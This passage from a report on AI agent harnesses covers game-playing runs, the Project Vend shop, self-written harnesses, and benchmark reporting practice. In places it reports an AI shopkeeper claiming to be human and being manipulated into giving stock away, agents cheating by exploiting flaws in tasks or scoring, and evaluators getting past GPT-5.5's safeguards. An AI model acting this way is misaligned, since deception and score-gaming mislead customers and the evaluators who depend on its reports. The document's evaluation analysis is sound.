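For comparison, Hu ran the same model and harness on Pokémon Crystal, which is set in a different region. In 763 turns, with several restarts, the model never got past the first route. Hu suggests that this is because the model's memory of Crystal is less detailed. But the model correctly identified the town it had to reach and failed to find a way past some ledges, so the difficulty of that stretch of map could also explain the result.

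Hu then tried two more games. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026) describes a run on an official game from 2002, after two changes to the harness. The prompt no longer specified what the model should put in its notes, and the harness no longer advised short button sequences. *The Brave Wanderer* (Hu, 2026) describes a run on Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made modification of an official game. Team Rocket Edition came out in January 2026, so a walkthrough is very unlikely to be in the training data.

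| After 2,000 turns | FireRed | Sapphire | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | One badge, on the route beyond | One badge, facing the second gym leader | Partway through the first mission |
| First badge | Turn 1,785 | About turn 1,110 | Not reached |
| Total cost | $73.50 | $93.87 | $113.44 |
| Output tokens per turn | 257 | About 340 | 461 |

In Sapphire, Fable 5 again wrote down the route and events in advance. In the fan-made game, it had no such plan. It learned the menus and battles, and after losing to another character it wrote a battle plan and won the rematch. But it got only as far as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes of play, compared with 2.5 to 3 hours in FireRed. The word "blocked" appeared 905 times in its text, up from 264.

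The model had the most trouble building a map of the area. On turn 456, it stood in front of a Pokémon Center and walked on. On turn 1,570, a character sent it to that building, and it recorded the errand correctly but went back to its starting point. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing where the Pokémon Center was.

Hu estimates that the model progressed three times as far in FireRed as in the fan-made game by hours of human play, and ten times as far by share of the main story. The second figure is misleading because the fan-made game is two to three times as long. Even the threefold gap reflects more than memorization, because the fan-made game opens in a warehouse maze that Hu considers much harder than FireRed's opening. Hu says the harness was the same as in FireRed but doesn't say whether it still included the changes made for Sapphire. Hu has proposed a better test, which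 would keep FireRed's graphics and rules but rearrange its map.

Models can also succeed without relying on memorized knowledge. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training cutoff. The random cards rule out a memorized solution, although much of the writing about the first game probably applies to the second.

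### Why the runs don't give a ranking

The step counts reported from these streams are not comparable. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* (2025) reports that GPT-5 finished the game in 6,470 steps and o3 in 18,184, but a step can be a single button press in one harness and a walk across the whole screen in another. Opus 4.7 needed fewer steps than Opus 4.6 partly because it could press more buttons in each step, and one viewer suspects that it pressed more buttons in total to reach the same points.

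In Hu's runs, Fable 5 won its first badge in 38% fewer turns in Sapphire than in FireRed. But it averaged 4.26 button presses per turn in Sapphire and 3.34 in FireRed. If those averages also held before the first badge, it needed only about 21% fewer presses in Sapphire.

Most of these results also come from a single run. Gemini once failed a challenge because it had no room in its bag for an item, and Claude's time in Mt. Moon varied widely between attempts. Bradshaw estimated in 2025 that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs and might take a year, by which time developers would have released new models.

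### The PokeAgent Challenge

A shorter test makes it practical to repeat runs. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) had agents play Pokémon Emerald, a close relative of Sapphire, up to the first gym leader. The route has 15 milestones, and agents that reach them all are ranked by completion time. Every agent receives the screen and a few facts about its team, such as health. The game keeps running while the model generates its next action.

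To separate the harness from the model, Karten and colleagues describe each agent by five features: how it receives the game state, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets, and any additional model training. They vary the model and the harness one at a time, running five frontier models in their own harness and comparing that harness with the coding harnesses Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

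The harness has a path-finding program, a way to look up game knowledge, and helper agents for battles, puzzles and checking whether the player has met an objective. A central agent keeps the overall route plan. With this harness, Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, but its runs took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. This threefold spread with the same model and harness is a good reason to distrust rankings based on single playthroughs. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best speedrunner took 18 minutes.

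Models with what Karten and colleagues call no harness completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogues. The coding harnesses did better but lost track of their progress in the game. Karten and colleagues attribute this to weak long-term memory and insufficiently detailed plans. That is plausible, but their own harness also included path-finding and other help designed for Pokémon, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that help from the effect of better memory and planning.

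The paper calls a harness a prerequisite for any progress. That was true of the models in its tests, but a newer model can progress with much less. Fable 5 beat Roxanne, the gym leader at the end of the paper's test route, in Sapphire with only screenshots, summaries and its own notes.

The researchers also ran a public competition in 2025. Of 22 teams with valid entries, six finished the route. The winner, Heatz, took 40 minutes 13 seconds. It used a language model to divide the route into subgoals and write a script for each, then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improve on them. The fastest entry that relied on a language model throughout took 1 hour 29 minutes. The team that needed the fewest actions, 649 to Heatz's 1,608, finished fifth because its agent took longer per action.

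### A shop run by Claude

Long public runs outside games are rarer. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Willison's *Project Vend* (2025), its tools included notes, web search, control over prices and a channel for talking to customers. Claudius lost money, sold metal cubes far below cost when employees pressed it to, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

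Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop's second phase, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also changed the instructions and tools. The shop had far fewer weeks with losses, and it expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic considers mandatory procedures among the most effective changes. Claudius used to answer requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Once it had to research both before replying, its quotes became higher and more realistic. The inventory system also began to show what each item had cost, which made it harder to sell at a loss by mistake. Payment links let Claudius collect money before ordering, and better prompts reduced unwise discounts.

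A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A separate agent that designed merchandise worked better, probably because its job was clearly distinct.

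Anthropic does not attribute any specific improvement to the newer models alone, and the data could not support such a claim because the models, tools and prompts changed over the same months. Customer behavior also changed, as employees grew tired of pressing for discounts.

Claudius was still gullible when it ran on newer models. It agreed to an onion futures contract that US law forbids, offered an employee a job as a security guard at less than the minimum wage, and accepted an unsupported claim about votes as grounds for announcing that another employee had been elected chief executive. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how journalists in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, where Anthropic had no control over the customers, talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Procedures can prevent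 ordinary business mistakes, but they are less effective against people trying to deceive the agent.

Andon Labs expanded its work in April 2026 by opening a shop in San Francisco, with an agent in charge, a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease.

### What emerges only after weeks

Some failures develop so slowly that an ordinary test would end before anyone noticed them. After 30,000 steps, Opus 4.6 looked about to finish the game, but it then spent months in Victory Road. By comparison, the text adventures in TextQuests end after 500 steps.

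False beliefs can last this long because the agent's notes preserve them. A belief that exists only in the conversation may disappear when the harness shortens the history. Once the agent has written it down, the harness shows it to the agent on every turn, and the agent may trust it more than the screen. In an early test of Hu's harness, a small model wrote in its notes that movement failed in every direction. It relied on that note for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run. Hu then added a line to the prompt telling the model that its notes are past guesses and that it should test them again.

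Claude 3.7 made a similar mistake in Pokémon Red when it marked a house as explored without having seen the back half. The exit it needed was there, and finding it took days. Such errors can be harmless. Throughout the Sapphire run, Fable 5's notes wrongly called the game Pokémon Ruby, the other version of the same game, but the error made no difference.

Models also tend to omit the information they most need from their notes. *Research Notes* reports that they often failed to record the solution to a puzzle that had taken them hours. They didn't realize it had been hard because they had no sense of elapsed time.

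In Project Vend, Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and its chief executive had been congratulating each other for hours overnight, in messages about "eternal transcendence". Stronger prompting eventually stopped this.

Long runs also show what persistence can achieve. Viewers often declared Opus 4.5's run hopeless, but it earned all eight badges. Any test with a reasonable step limit would have recorded Silph Co. as a failure. The model got through after weeks of searching because it happened to pick up the card, so its success there doesn't mean it had worked out what the obstacle required.

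## Harnesses written by the model

In the early Pokémon streams, when a model got stuck, people added a map, a path-finder or a critic to its harness. A model that can program could build such aids itself. Researchers have tested this by starting a model with a nearly empty harness and letting it write its own notes, reusable code, helper agents and instructions during the task. The agent still depends on a harness, but the model supplies the task knowledge in it. This partly answers ARC Prize's worry that a score might measure the people who prepared for the test.

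### Continual Harness

The best-documented example is described by Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*. It grew out of the Gemini Pokémon stream, where later versions of the harness gave the model tools for defining its own helpers. Continual Harness has four parts that the agent can edit while it plays:

- The system prompt holds the current strategy, including theories to test and known mistakes.
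- The memory holds facts and possible rules.
- Skills are saved Python programs that analyze the current screen or carry out a series of actions.
- Subagents are further calls to the model, each with its own context, for jobs such as fighting a battle.

A separate call to the same model, the Refiner, also revises these parts at regular intervals:

1. The Refiner reads the record of recent play and looks for signs of trouble, such as walking in circles, failed tool calls or a stalled goal.
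2. It rewrites the prompt to address them.
3. It creates subagents for recurring jobs and deletes those that have not helped.
4. It turns successful sequences of actions into skills and repairs programs that crashed.
5. It adds missing memories and corrects outdated ones.
6. The game continues from the same position with the revised harness.

People designed the four categories, the editing tools and the Refiner's procedure, so the harness is empty only of knowledge about the game.

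In tests on the early parts of Pokémon Red and Emerald, Continual Harness needed far fewer button presses than a minimal harness. It closed more than half of the gap between the minimal harness and one that experts built by hand. The remaining gap was mostly in gyms with a lot of dialogue and in long battles.

The benefit depended on the model. The table gives the median share of 31 Emerald milestones that each Gemini 3 model reached in 24-hour runs, with the cost:

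| Model | Minimal harness | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98%, $215 | 100%, $130 |
| Flash | 77%, $30 | 80%, $42 |
| Flash-Lite | 20%, $11 | 3% to 13%, at similar or higher cost |

Pro could already reach almost every milestone, so the main gain was a 40% lower cost. The figure for Flash comes from runs that began with a harness saved from an earlier success, and Flash's results varied widely when it started without one. Flash-Lite did worse with every version, probably because it could not maintain a useful harness and play at the same time.

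*Evo-Harness* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another method. Three Claude Opus models gained 3.7 to 4.5 points, while Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS gained about 1 point. Stronger models often gained less than weaker ones from a better ready-made harness, but they can gain more when the model has to write the harness, because writing it demands more of the model.

### The comparison with Hermes

In a later article, also titled *Continual Harness*, Karten tested Continual Harness against Hermes on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Hermes can also run code and save memories and skills. Both harnesses used Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the same information from the games and played each game once.

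For this test, the Refiner also ran after each completed level and each lost game. Each memory had a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (a rule confirmed repeatedly). The ratings were meant to keep the model from later treating guesses as facts, which had happened in several Pokémon runs.

| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Total cost | $774 | $5,674 |
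| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Actions on completed levels, as a multiple of the human baseline | 1.48 | 15.30 |

Hermes completed more levels but scored less than half as much, because ARC-AGI-3 scores each level by squaring the ratio of human actions to agent actions. An agent that takes 1.48 times as many actions as a human gets 46% of the credit for a level, and one that takes 15.30 times as many gets 0.4%.

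Karten attributes the efficiency mainly to saved skills, which produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions. Hermes used 86% of its 18,717 tool calls to run one-off code and only about 13 (0.07%) to save a skill or memory. It kept rewriting the same kinds of program, such as route searches and grid parsers. Reuse helps in these games because later levels build on earlier ones.

Skills explain the lower cost more directly than they explain the lower number of actions, because rewriting a program uses tokens but no moves in the game. A saved program reduces moves only if it also preserves what the agent has learned about the rules, so that the agent doesn't have to explore again. The Refiner probably also helped preserve this knowledge. In the game lp85, it wrote most of the early memories after rereading the record of play. Karten reports no run without skills or without the Refiner, so their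 separate contributions are unknown.

The two harnesses also had different stopping rules. Continual Harness ended a game when a level took more than five times the human baseline, when the game reached 5,000 actions, or when it cost more than $100. Hermes could continue for 10,000 actions, so its average includes levels it finished after very long searches that Continual Harness would have cut off. This exaggerates the gaps in actions and cost, and may explain Hermes's six extra levels. It can't explain the difference in score, because the looser limit could only raise Hermes's score. A slow success still earns a little credit and opens the next level.

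Other harnesses have scored much higher on the same games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists OPINE-World at 78.4% for $1,040. In that system, one agent plays while another writes and tests a simulation of the game. Entries can use different models, so the scores do not show which harness design is best.

### PRO-LONG and its complete log

Continual Harness relies on the model to decide what to save. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the harness log every observation, action and outcome, along with a short statement of the agent's plan. The agent runs in a coding harness such as Codex or Claude Code and writes programs to search the log.

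With a limit of 500 actions per game, the log raised GPT-5.5's average score on the public games from 24.0% to 41.2%. The average gain across three frontier models was 18 points. The log helped most in games where the current screen does not reveal the rules. In m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 scored 34.2% without the log and 100% in all five runs with it. In sb26 and cd82, where the screen shows most of what a player needs, GPT-5.5 did well with or without the log. This supports the idea that memory matters most when an agent can't recover information by looking again.

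Fox and colleagues then added GPT-5.5's tools one step at a time:

| Tools for using the log | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| + text search | 27.2% |
| + Python | 38.3% |
| + writing and editing files | 41.2% |

They also deleted the agent's own files after every model call. This barely changed the score when the agent had the log (41.2% to 40.7%), but lowered it from 24.0% to 19.9% when it didn't. Files the agent writes itself seem to matter less when the harness keeps a complete record. This does not refute Karten's account of saved skills, because the PRO-LONG agent kept up to about 250,000 tokens of its conversation, and programs it had written earlier may still have been in it.

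ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG and found that it wrote a set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board, simulate the rules and search for a plan. In tu93, the maze with guards and patrols, Astra began with a program for finding routes. It then wrote one for combat and another for the patrols' movements, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. In more complicated games, it built small software libraries.

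ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human participants had no such tools. That is right for a comparison with people, since a program can simulate thousands of routes without using a move. But Astra wrote the programs itself, so they are evidence that it understood the rules. Astra also scored almost 100% with the Provider Adapter, so it didn't need code to do well.

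### How well models build harnesses

An agent playing a game writes a harness for its own immediate use. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can write one that works on tasks it has not seen. Nine models each received a simple harness with a command line and a way to submit an answer. They had up to 20 rounds to improve it, using results on 160 practice tasks. The researchers then tested each model's final harness on 448 other tasks, always with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent.

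| Harness | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Improved by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Built by people for each kind of task | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol did best and came within about a point of the human-built harnesses. Nearly four-fifths of its gain came from the search tasks, for which it wrote tools to search the web and clean up web pages. Much of the improvement therefore came from adding an obvious missing tool. Huang and colleagues emphasize that Sol beat the human-built harness on general tasks, but its lead was only two tasks out of 64 in a single run.

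The choice of tasks also favors large gains. Huang and colleagues ran 2,329 candidate tasks in 12 harnesses that models had written, and preferred tasks on which the better harnesses scored higher. This makes the benchmark good at comparing models as harness builders, but the same harness improvements would probably raise scores less on an ordinary mix of tasks.

Several models found a good design early and then made it worse. *Prime Agent* (2026), a general-purpose harness based on Continual Harness, guards against this by keeping a version of every edit so that the agent can undo it. The agent also can't rewrite the base prompt.

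Weak models can benefit from a harness written by a stronger model. With a harness improved by GLM-5.2, the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 13.9 to 29.2 on Evo-Bench. GLM-5.2 itself rose from 38.0 to 48.4 with a harness it had improved for its own use. Flash-Lite's poor results with Continual Harness therefore don't show that small models can't use a good harness. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) also distinguishes using a harness from improving one, and concludes that a small or specialized model needs another model to edit its harness.

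In *Doc2Harness*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) set the larger task of building a complete coding harness from a written specification. They compiled the specification from the documentation of 12 existing products and supplied about 70 lines of starting code. A typical finished harness had about 16,000 lines. They then ran each harness through 328 tests, using a scripted stand-in for the language model so that a real model's random variation could not affect the result.

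GPT-6 Astra passed 53.05% of the tests, averaged over three builds, and the weakest of the 19 models passed 27.44%. Failures were concentrated in functions that involve several parts of the program. For example, a rule against reading files outside the working folder has to hold for every tool that can open a file. The tests measure whether a harness follows its specification, not whether it helps a model complete tasks, so a harness could fail many of them and still be useful for playing a puzzle game.

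### Better design or more attempts?

Improving a harness involves running the agent many times, and repeated attempts raise scores even when the harness stays the same. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares harness improvement with repeated attempts on the same budget. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, three models averaged 68.2% with the original harness, 67.4% after five rounds of harness improvement, and 72.3% when they made five independent attempts and chose the best.

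When the methods could use the benchmark's own tests for feedback and selection, independent attempts reached 82.0% and the improved harness 69.7%. The researchers also improved harnesses on one set of tasks and tested them on another, where the average score was 63.2% both before and after the changes. The second set had only 34 tasks, so a gain of a few points could have gone undetected, but there is no sign of the large gains that studies report when they test on the same tasks they used for improvement.

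ARC-AGI-3 gave the opposite result. Wang and colleagues started from VISTA with its memory features turned off, and allowed 2,000 actions:

| What the agent could revise | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only its solution | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its memory, skills and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Part of the gain comes from restoring memory that the starting harness lacked. The increase from the second row to the third, 18.2 points for Claude and 12.3 for GPT, is better evidence that self-written tools help. Extra attempts can't explain it, since the budget was the same in both rows. But the agents adapted to one game at a time, so the result does not show that their tools would help in another game.

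It is plausible that a new harness helps more on ARC-AGI-3 than on Terminal-Bench. A command line is enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve, so a new harness can't help much. The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game are unfamiliar and carry over from level to level, so they are worth writing down or turning into a program.

### Moving harness functions into the model

If models can write their own harnesses, training might eventually make much of the harness unnecessary. Training has already done this for step-by-step reasoning, but only partly for memory, since even GPT-6 Astra did much worse when the harness discarded its reasoning.

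Karten and colleagues trained Gemma 4, an open model, inside a harness. Gemma played Pokémon Red for 256 steps while the Refiner revised its harness. A second model scored each step, and Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied better actions for the stretches that scored poorly. After training on those corrections, Gemma continued from the same point in the game. It kept reaching new milestones over successive rounds, which it had not done in earlier stages of training. Gemma still played inside the harness, so this shows a model learning to use a harness rather than to do without one.

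Other researchers have removed the harness after training. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) cites a method called Harness-Zero, which trains a model to reproduce what it did with an optimized harness. The paper obtains a similar result by training a model on its own runs, but success depended on the model's size.

Training in one harness can also make a model depend on that harness. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, compared models trained for coding with the models they started from, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Both of the trained models below learned from recordings of agents working in OpenHands:

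| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, trained from it | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, trained from it | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, partly because training had added 24.5 points in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode because it wrote its tool commands in a format that OpenCode could not read, so most of its attempts contained no usable action.

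Thangarajah and colleagues attribute these drops to the training, since the original models' scores vary less between harnesses. The variation is smaller in percentage points, but the original models also started with much lower scores. Qwen3-32B kept only 28% of its OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent, while SWE-Lego kept 71%. The researchers also used published OpenHands scores for both trained models without reproducing them, so differences in test conditions may explain part of the drops.

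The gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, can also depend on the harness. Li and colleagues cite a system called Polar, which trained the same Qwen model in different harnesses. The model improved by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the harness made for it, and by 22.6 points in Codex. Much of the larger gain may have come from learning the conventions of an unfamiliar harness.

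Some skills transfer between harnesses. Thangarajah and colleagues trained a model on 576 successful runs in Claude Code, each of which began with an explicit plan, and the model also improved in harnesses it had not seen during training. Training on several formats did not guarantee transfer. Another model in their study, Nex-N1, had been trained this way and scored about 50% in both OpenHands and Claude Code, but only 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

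## Reporting an agent's capability

The coding model SWE-Lego completed 52.6% of its tasks in OpenHands and 8.4% in OpenCode. Both scores are correct, and which one matters depends on what the reader wants to know. People use a single score to answer at least three questions, which call for different tests:

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| How do the models compare? | Every model gets the same tasks, budget and harness, or the same few harnesses chosen in advance |
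| What is the most this model can do? | The model gets the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user could put together |
| How will this product behave in use? | The product runs as released, with its real permissions and safeguards, many times on realistic requests |

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises outside organizations on testing AI models. It similarly distinguishes between comparisons, estimates of the most a system can do, and tests of safeguards, which are the filters and monitors that protect a product against misuse.

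### Comparing models

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models in April 2026. It controlled the harness and token budget, and ran agent tasks in a simple ReAct loop. DeepSeek completed 74% of SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.5 81%. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompt, harness and budget. The comparison is still fair under CAISI's conditions, but DeepSeek could probably score higher than 74% with a different setup.

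The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that newer models gain more from a larger budget, so giving every model the same low budget hides part of the newer models' lead. A common harness can also favor some models. OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex for comparing coding agents, but METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) points out that Codex is optimized for OpenAI's models. OpenAI also recommends using several harnesses chosen in advance, which its competitors would find easier to accept.

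Zhu and colleagues add that the environment must also stay fixed. Researchers who rechecked BrowseComp, a set of web research tasks, against saved copies of web pages found that many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible. Two models tested months apart might score differently because the web had changed.

### Eliciting what a model can do

To evaluators, *elicitation* means using better prompts, tools, harnesses or budgets to draw out abilities that a plain test would miss. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance by the same amount as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

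Changing only the token budget can make a large difference to an agent's score. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the strongest models' time horizon on short cybersecurity tasks (the length of task they complete 80% of the time) rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores against budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the last score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. A larger budget doesn't always help, though. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, perhaps because a model can't check a medical answer by running it, as it can with code.

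This matters most when a company or government has to decide whether a model is safe to release. One of AISI's tests, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure and might have concluded that the model lacked the capability, but an attacker with more money could exceed that limit. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 also did better on simulated networks when the harness used compaction, and calls avoidable under-elicitation a "measurement failure".

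Outside evaluators can't always tell whether they have found the best setup. When METR judged that further development of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk if trends held, it relied partly on what OpenAI had told it about elicitation. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes drawn out hidden abilities long after a model's release. A decision based on a low score therefore needs to allow for later improvements in the harness.

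The opposite error is to treat success with a specially prepared harness as a general ability. With the Duke harness, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on another. Developing the harness on one set of tasks and testing it on another guards against this error. AISI's protocol includes checks for leaked test data and for differences between the two sets.

Agents can also inflate a score by cheating. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR reviewed the runs and stopped counting successes that exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring. CAISI has also found agents using their tools to cheat, and built a program to search its old transcripts for cheating.

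The right setup for judging risk depends on the attacker, and it is not always the strongest one possible. AISI considers how much expertise and computing power a particular kind of attacker would have, and OpenAI warns that too large a budget can exaggerate a threat. A test with a 100-million-token budget and an expert's harness is appropriate for judging the risk from a well-funded criminal group but is little help in judging the risk from a casual user.

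### Testing a product

How evaluators should treat a refusal depends on whether they are testing a model's capability or a product with safeguards. If a model declines to write malicious code in a capability test, evaluators can't tell from the refusal whether it could have written the code, so OpenAI recommends reporting how many results refusals affected. In a product test, the same refusal is correct behavior, but evaluators still have to test how easily someone can get around it. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a way past the safeguards and had Codex build a harness that applied the method automatically, turn after turn.

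The average score also matters less for a product than the failures users will encounter. The Princeton researchers who measured consistency across repeated runs report in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that agents often recover well from a timeout or a malformed response, but may fail when someone words the same request differently. They also argue that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent whose work a person checks but not for one that acts alone.

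Products also change quickly. Liu and Han used Claude Code releases from 2.1.259 to 2.1.280 in one study, so a report that names only "Claude Code" does not identify which version the evaluators tested.

### The case for disclosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues argue that benchmark results are incomplete unless they describe the harness. They base this on their Binding Constraint Thesis, which is that when frontier models of similar ability attempt long tasks, scores often vary as much between harnesses as between models, or more. They accept that an experiment could refute the thesis by finding more variation between models under those conditions.

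They ran such an experiment on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with two runs per combination. The "minimal" harness kept the whole history and did not retry failed tool calls. The "improved" harness added summaries, retries and clearer error messages, and the "full" harness also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
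| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The average variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance between models. The harness effect is real here, since every model improved at each step in both runs. But the ratio is large because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose three models that a leaderboard had placed within 0.8 points of one another, which left little variation between models. They also count six reversals in the ranking of two models, but three of these depend on a half-point lead, or one attempt out of 200.

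Liu and Han's study, which included reruns, gives a different picture. Two of their seven models differ too much in ability from the rest to help test the thesis, but the other five averaged between 39% and 53% on the 45 hard tasks. The variance between these five models, calculated in the same way from their results, is about three times the variance between harnesses. For the three closest models, which averaged 47% to 53%, it is about 1.5 times the harness variance, a difference that chance could easily explain. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) also found differences of only 0 to 8 points between harnesses running the same model, and all but the largest were compatible with zero. However, the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

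The thesis therefore holds for closely matched models in harnesses of very different quality, but the evidence does not support it for mature coding harnesses. The case for disclosing the harness is stronger. Even if changing the harness usually makes little difference, readers need to know which one produced a score to recognize the exceptions, such as OpenCode's reply limit with Qwen3.8-27B.

Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark result come with a Harness Card describing the computing environment and limits, tools, context handling, retry and stopping rules, logs, output checks, and the agent's permissions. They also propose that evaluators, where possible, run at least two models in at least two harnesses and report how much of the variation in results comes from the model and how much from the harness.

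The card does not explicitly cover whether the harness retains the model's private reasoning, which the two-settings experiment on ARC-AGI-3 suggests can matter a great deal. It also leaves out cost and the number of runs. OpenAI's reporting list includes cost, attempts and the model's reasoning setting, along with checks for cheating, refusals and leaked answers.

Official guidance is less specific about harnesses. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft from CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends stating the purpose of a test, reporting uncertainty and not claiming more than the test supports. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, leaves harness design out of its scope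 and refers readers to the NIST draft and to METR.

### A comparison across two setups

News reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, mixing results from two harnesses, the Provider Adapter and the Standard harness. ARC Prize had published Astra's scores on both harnesses on launch day. TNW acknowledges that one of its follow-up articles used the same comparison to describe Astra as equal to humans.

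The reported gain was 92 points. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, 55 points above Sol, so the other 37 points came from comparing different setups. The progress was large either way, but the mixed comparison made it look as if the new model alone had raised the score from near zero to near 100%.

According to TNW, Fortune found that OpenAI had altered five other figures in its announcement after publication. One was Sol's score on the ExploitBench benchmark, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the new figure reflected a reasoning level that OpenAI does not offer to customers. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggested that developers explain what changed whenever they revise a published score.

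### An example report

The table below reports one configuration from the experiment by Zhang and colleagues: GPT-5.4 in the full harness.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Comparing GPT-5.4 with two other models under fixed conditions |
| Result | 63.5% of tasks completed |
| Runs | Two, with 64% and 63% |
| 95% interval | About 54% to 73% |
| Model version | GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's API with default settings; no dated version stated |
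| Harness version | The researchers' own "full" configuration; no release number stated |
| Memory policy | About 32,000 tokens of context; the harness summarizes older steps and retrieves the five most relevant by keyword; retained reasoning not stated |
| Tools | Only those relevant to the task, with short descriptions and structured error messages |
| Checks and recovery | A self-check at every step; the harness can go back up to three saved states |
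| Limits | 50 steps, 120 seconds per step, 4,096 tokens per reply |
| Internet access | Not stated |
| Task set | 100 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, sampled by difficulty with random seed 42 |
| Cost | $23.05 and 10.0 million tokens; $0.18 per solved task if the total covers both runs |
| Checks for copied solutions | Not stated |

The interval is much wider than the one-point difference between the runs because it also covers the uncertainty from using only 100 tasks. It is slightly too wide because it doesn't account for the second run. A more exact interval would require per-task results.

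Some of the missing entries could change how a reader interprets the score. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents with internet access often looked up the published fixes, so a report on these tasks should state whether the agent was online. The reply limit is also very low for a model that reasons at length. CAISI's simple ReAct agent completed 73% of the full benchmark with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, at a very high reasoning setting. The 63.5% is therefore useful for comparing the three models under these conditions, but it is probably well below the best GPT-5.4 can do.
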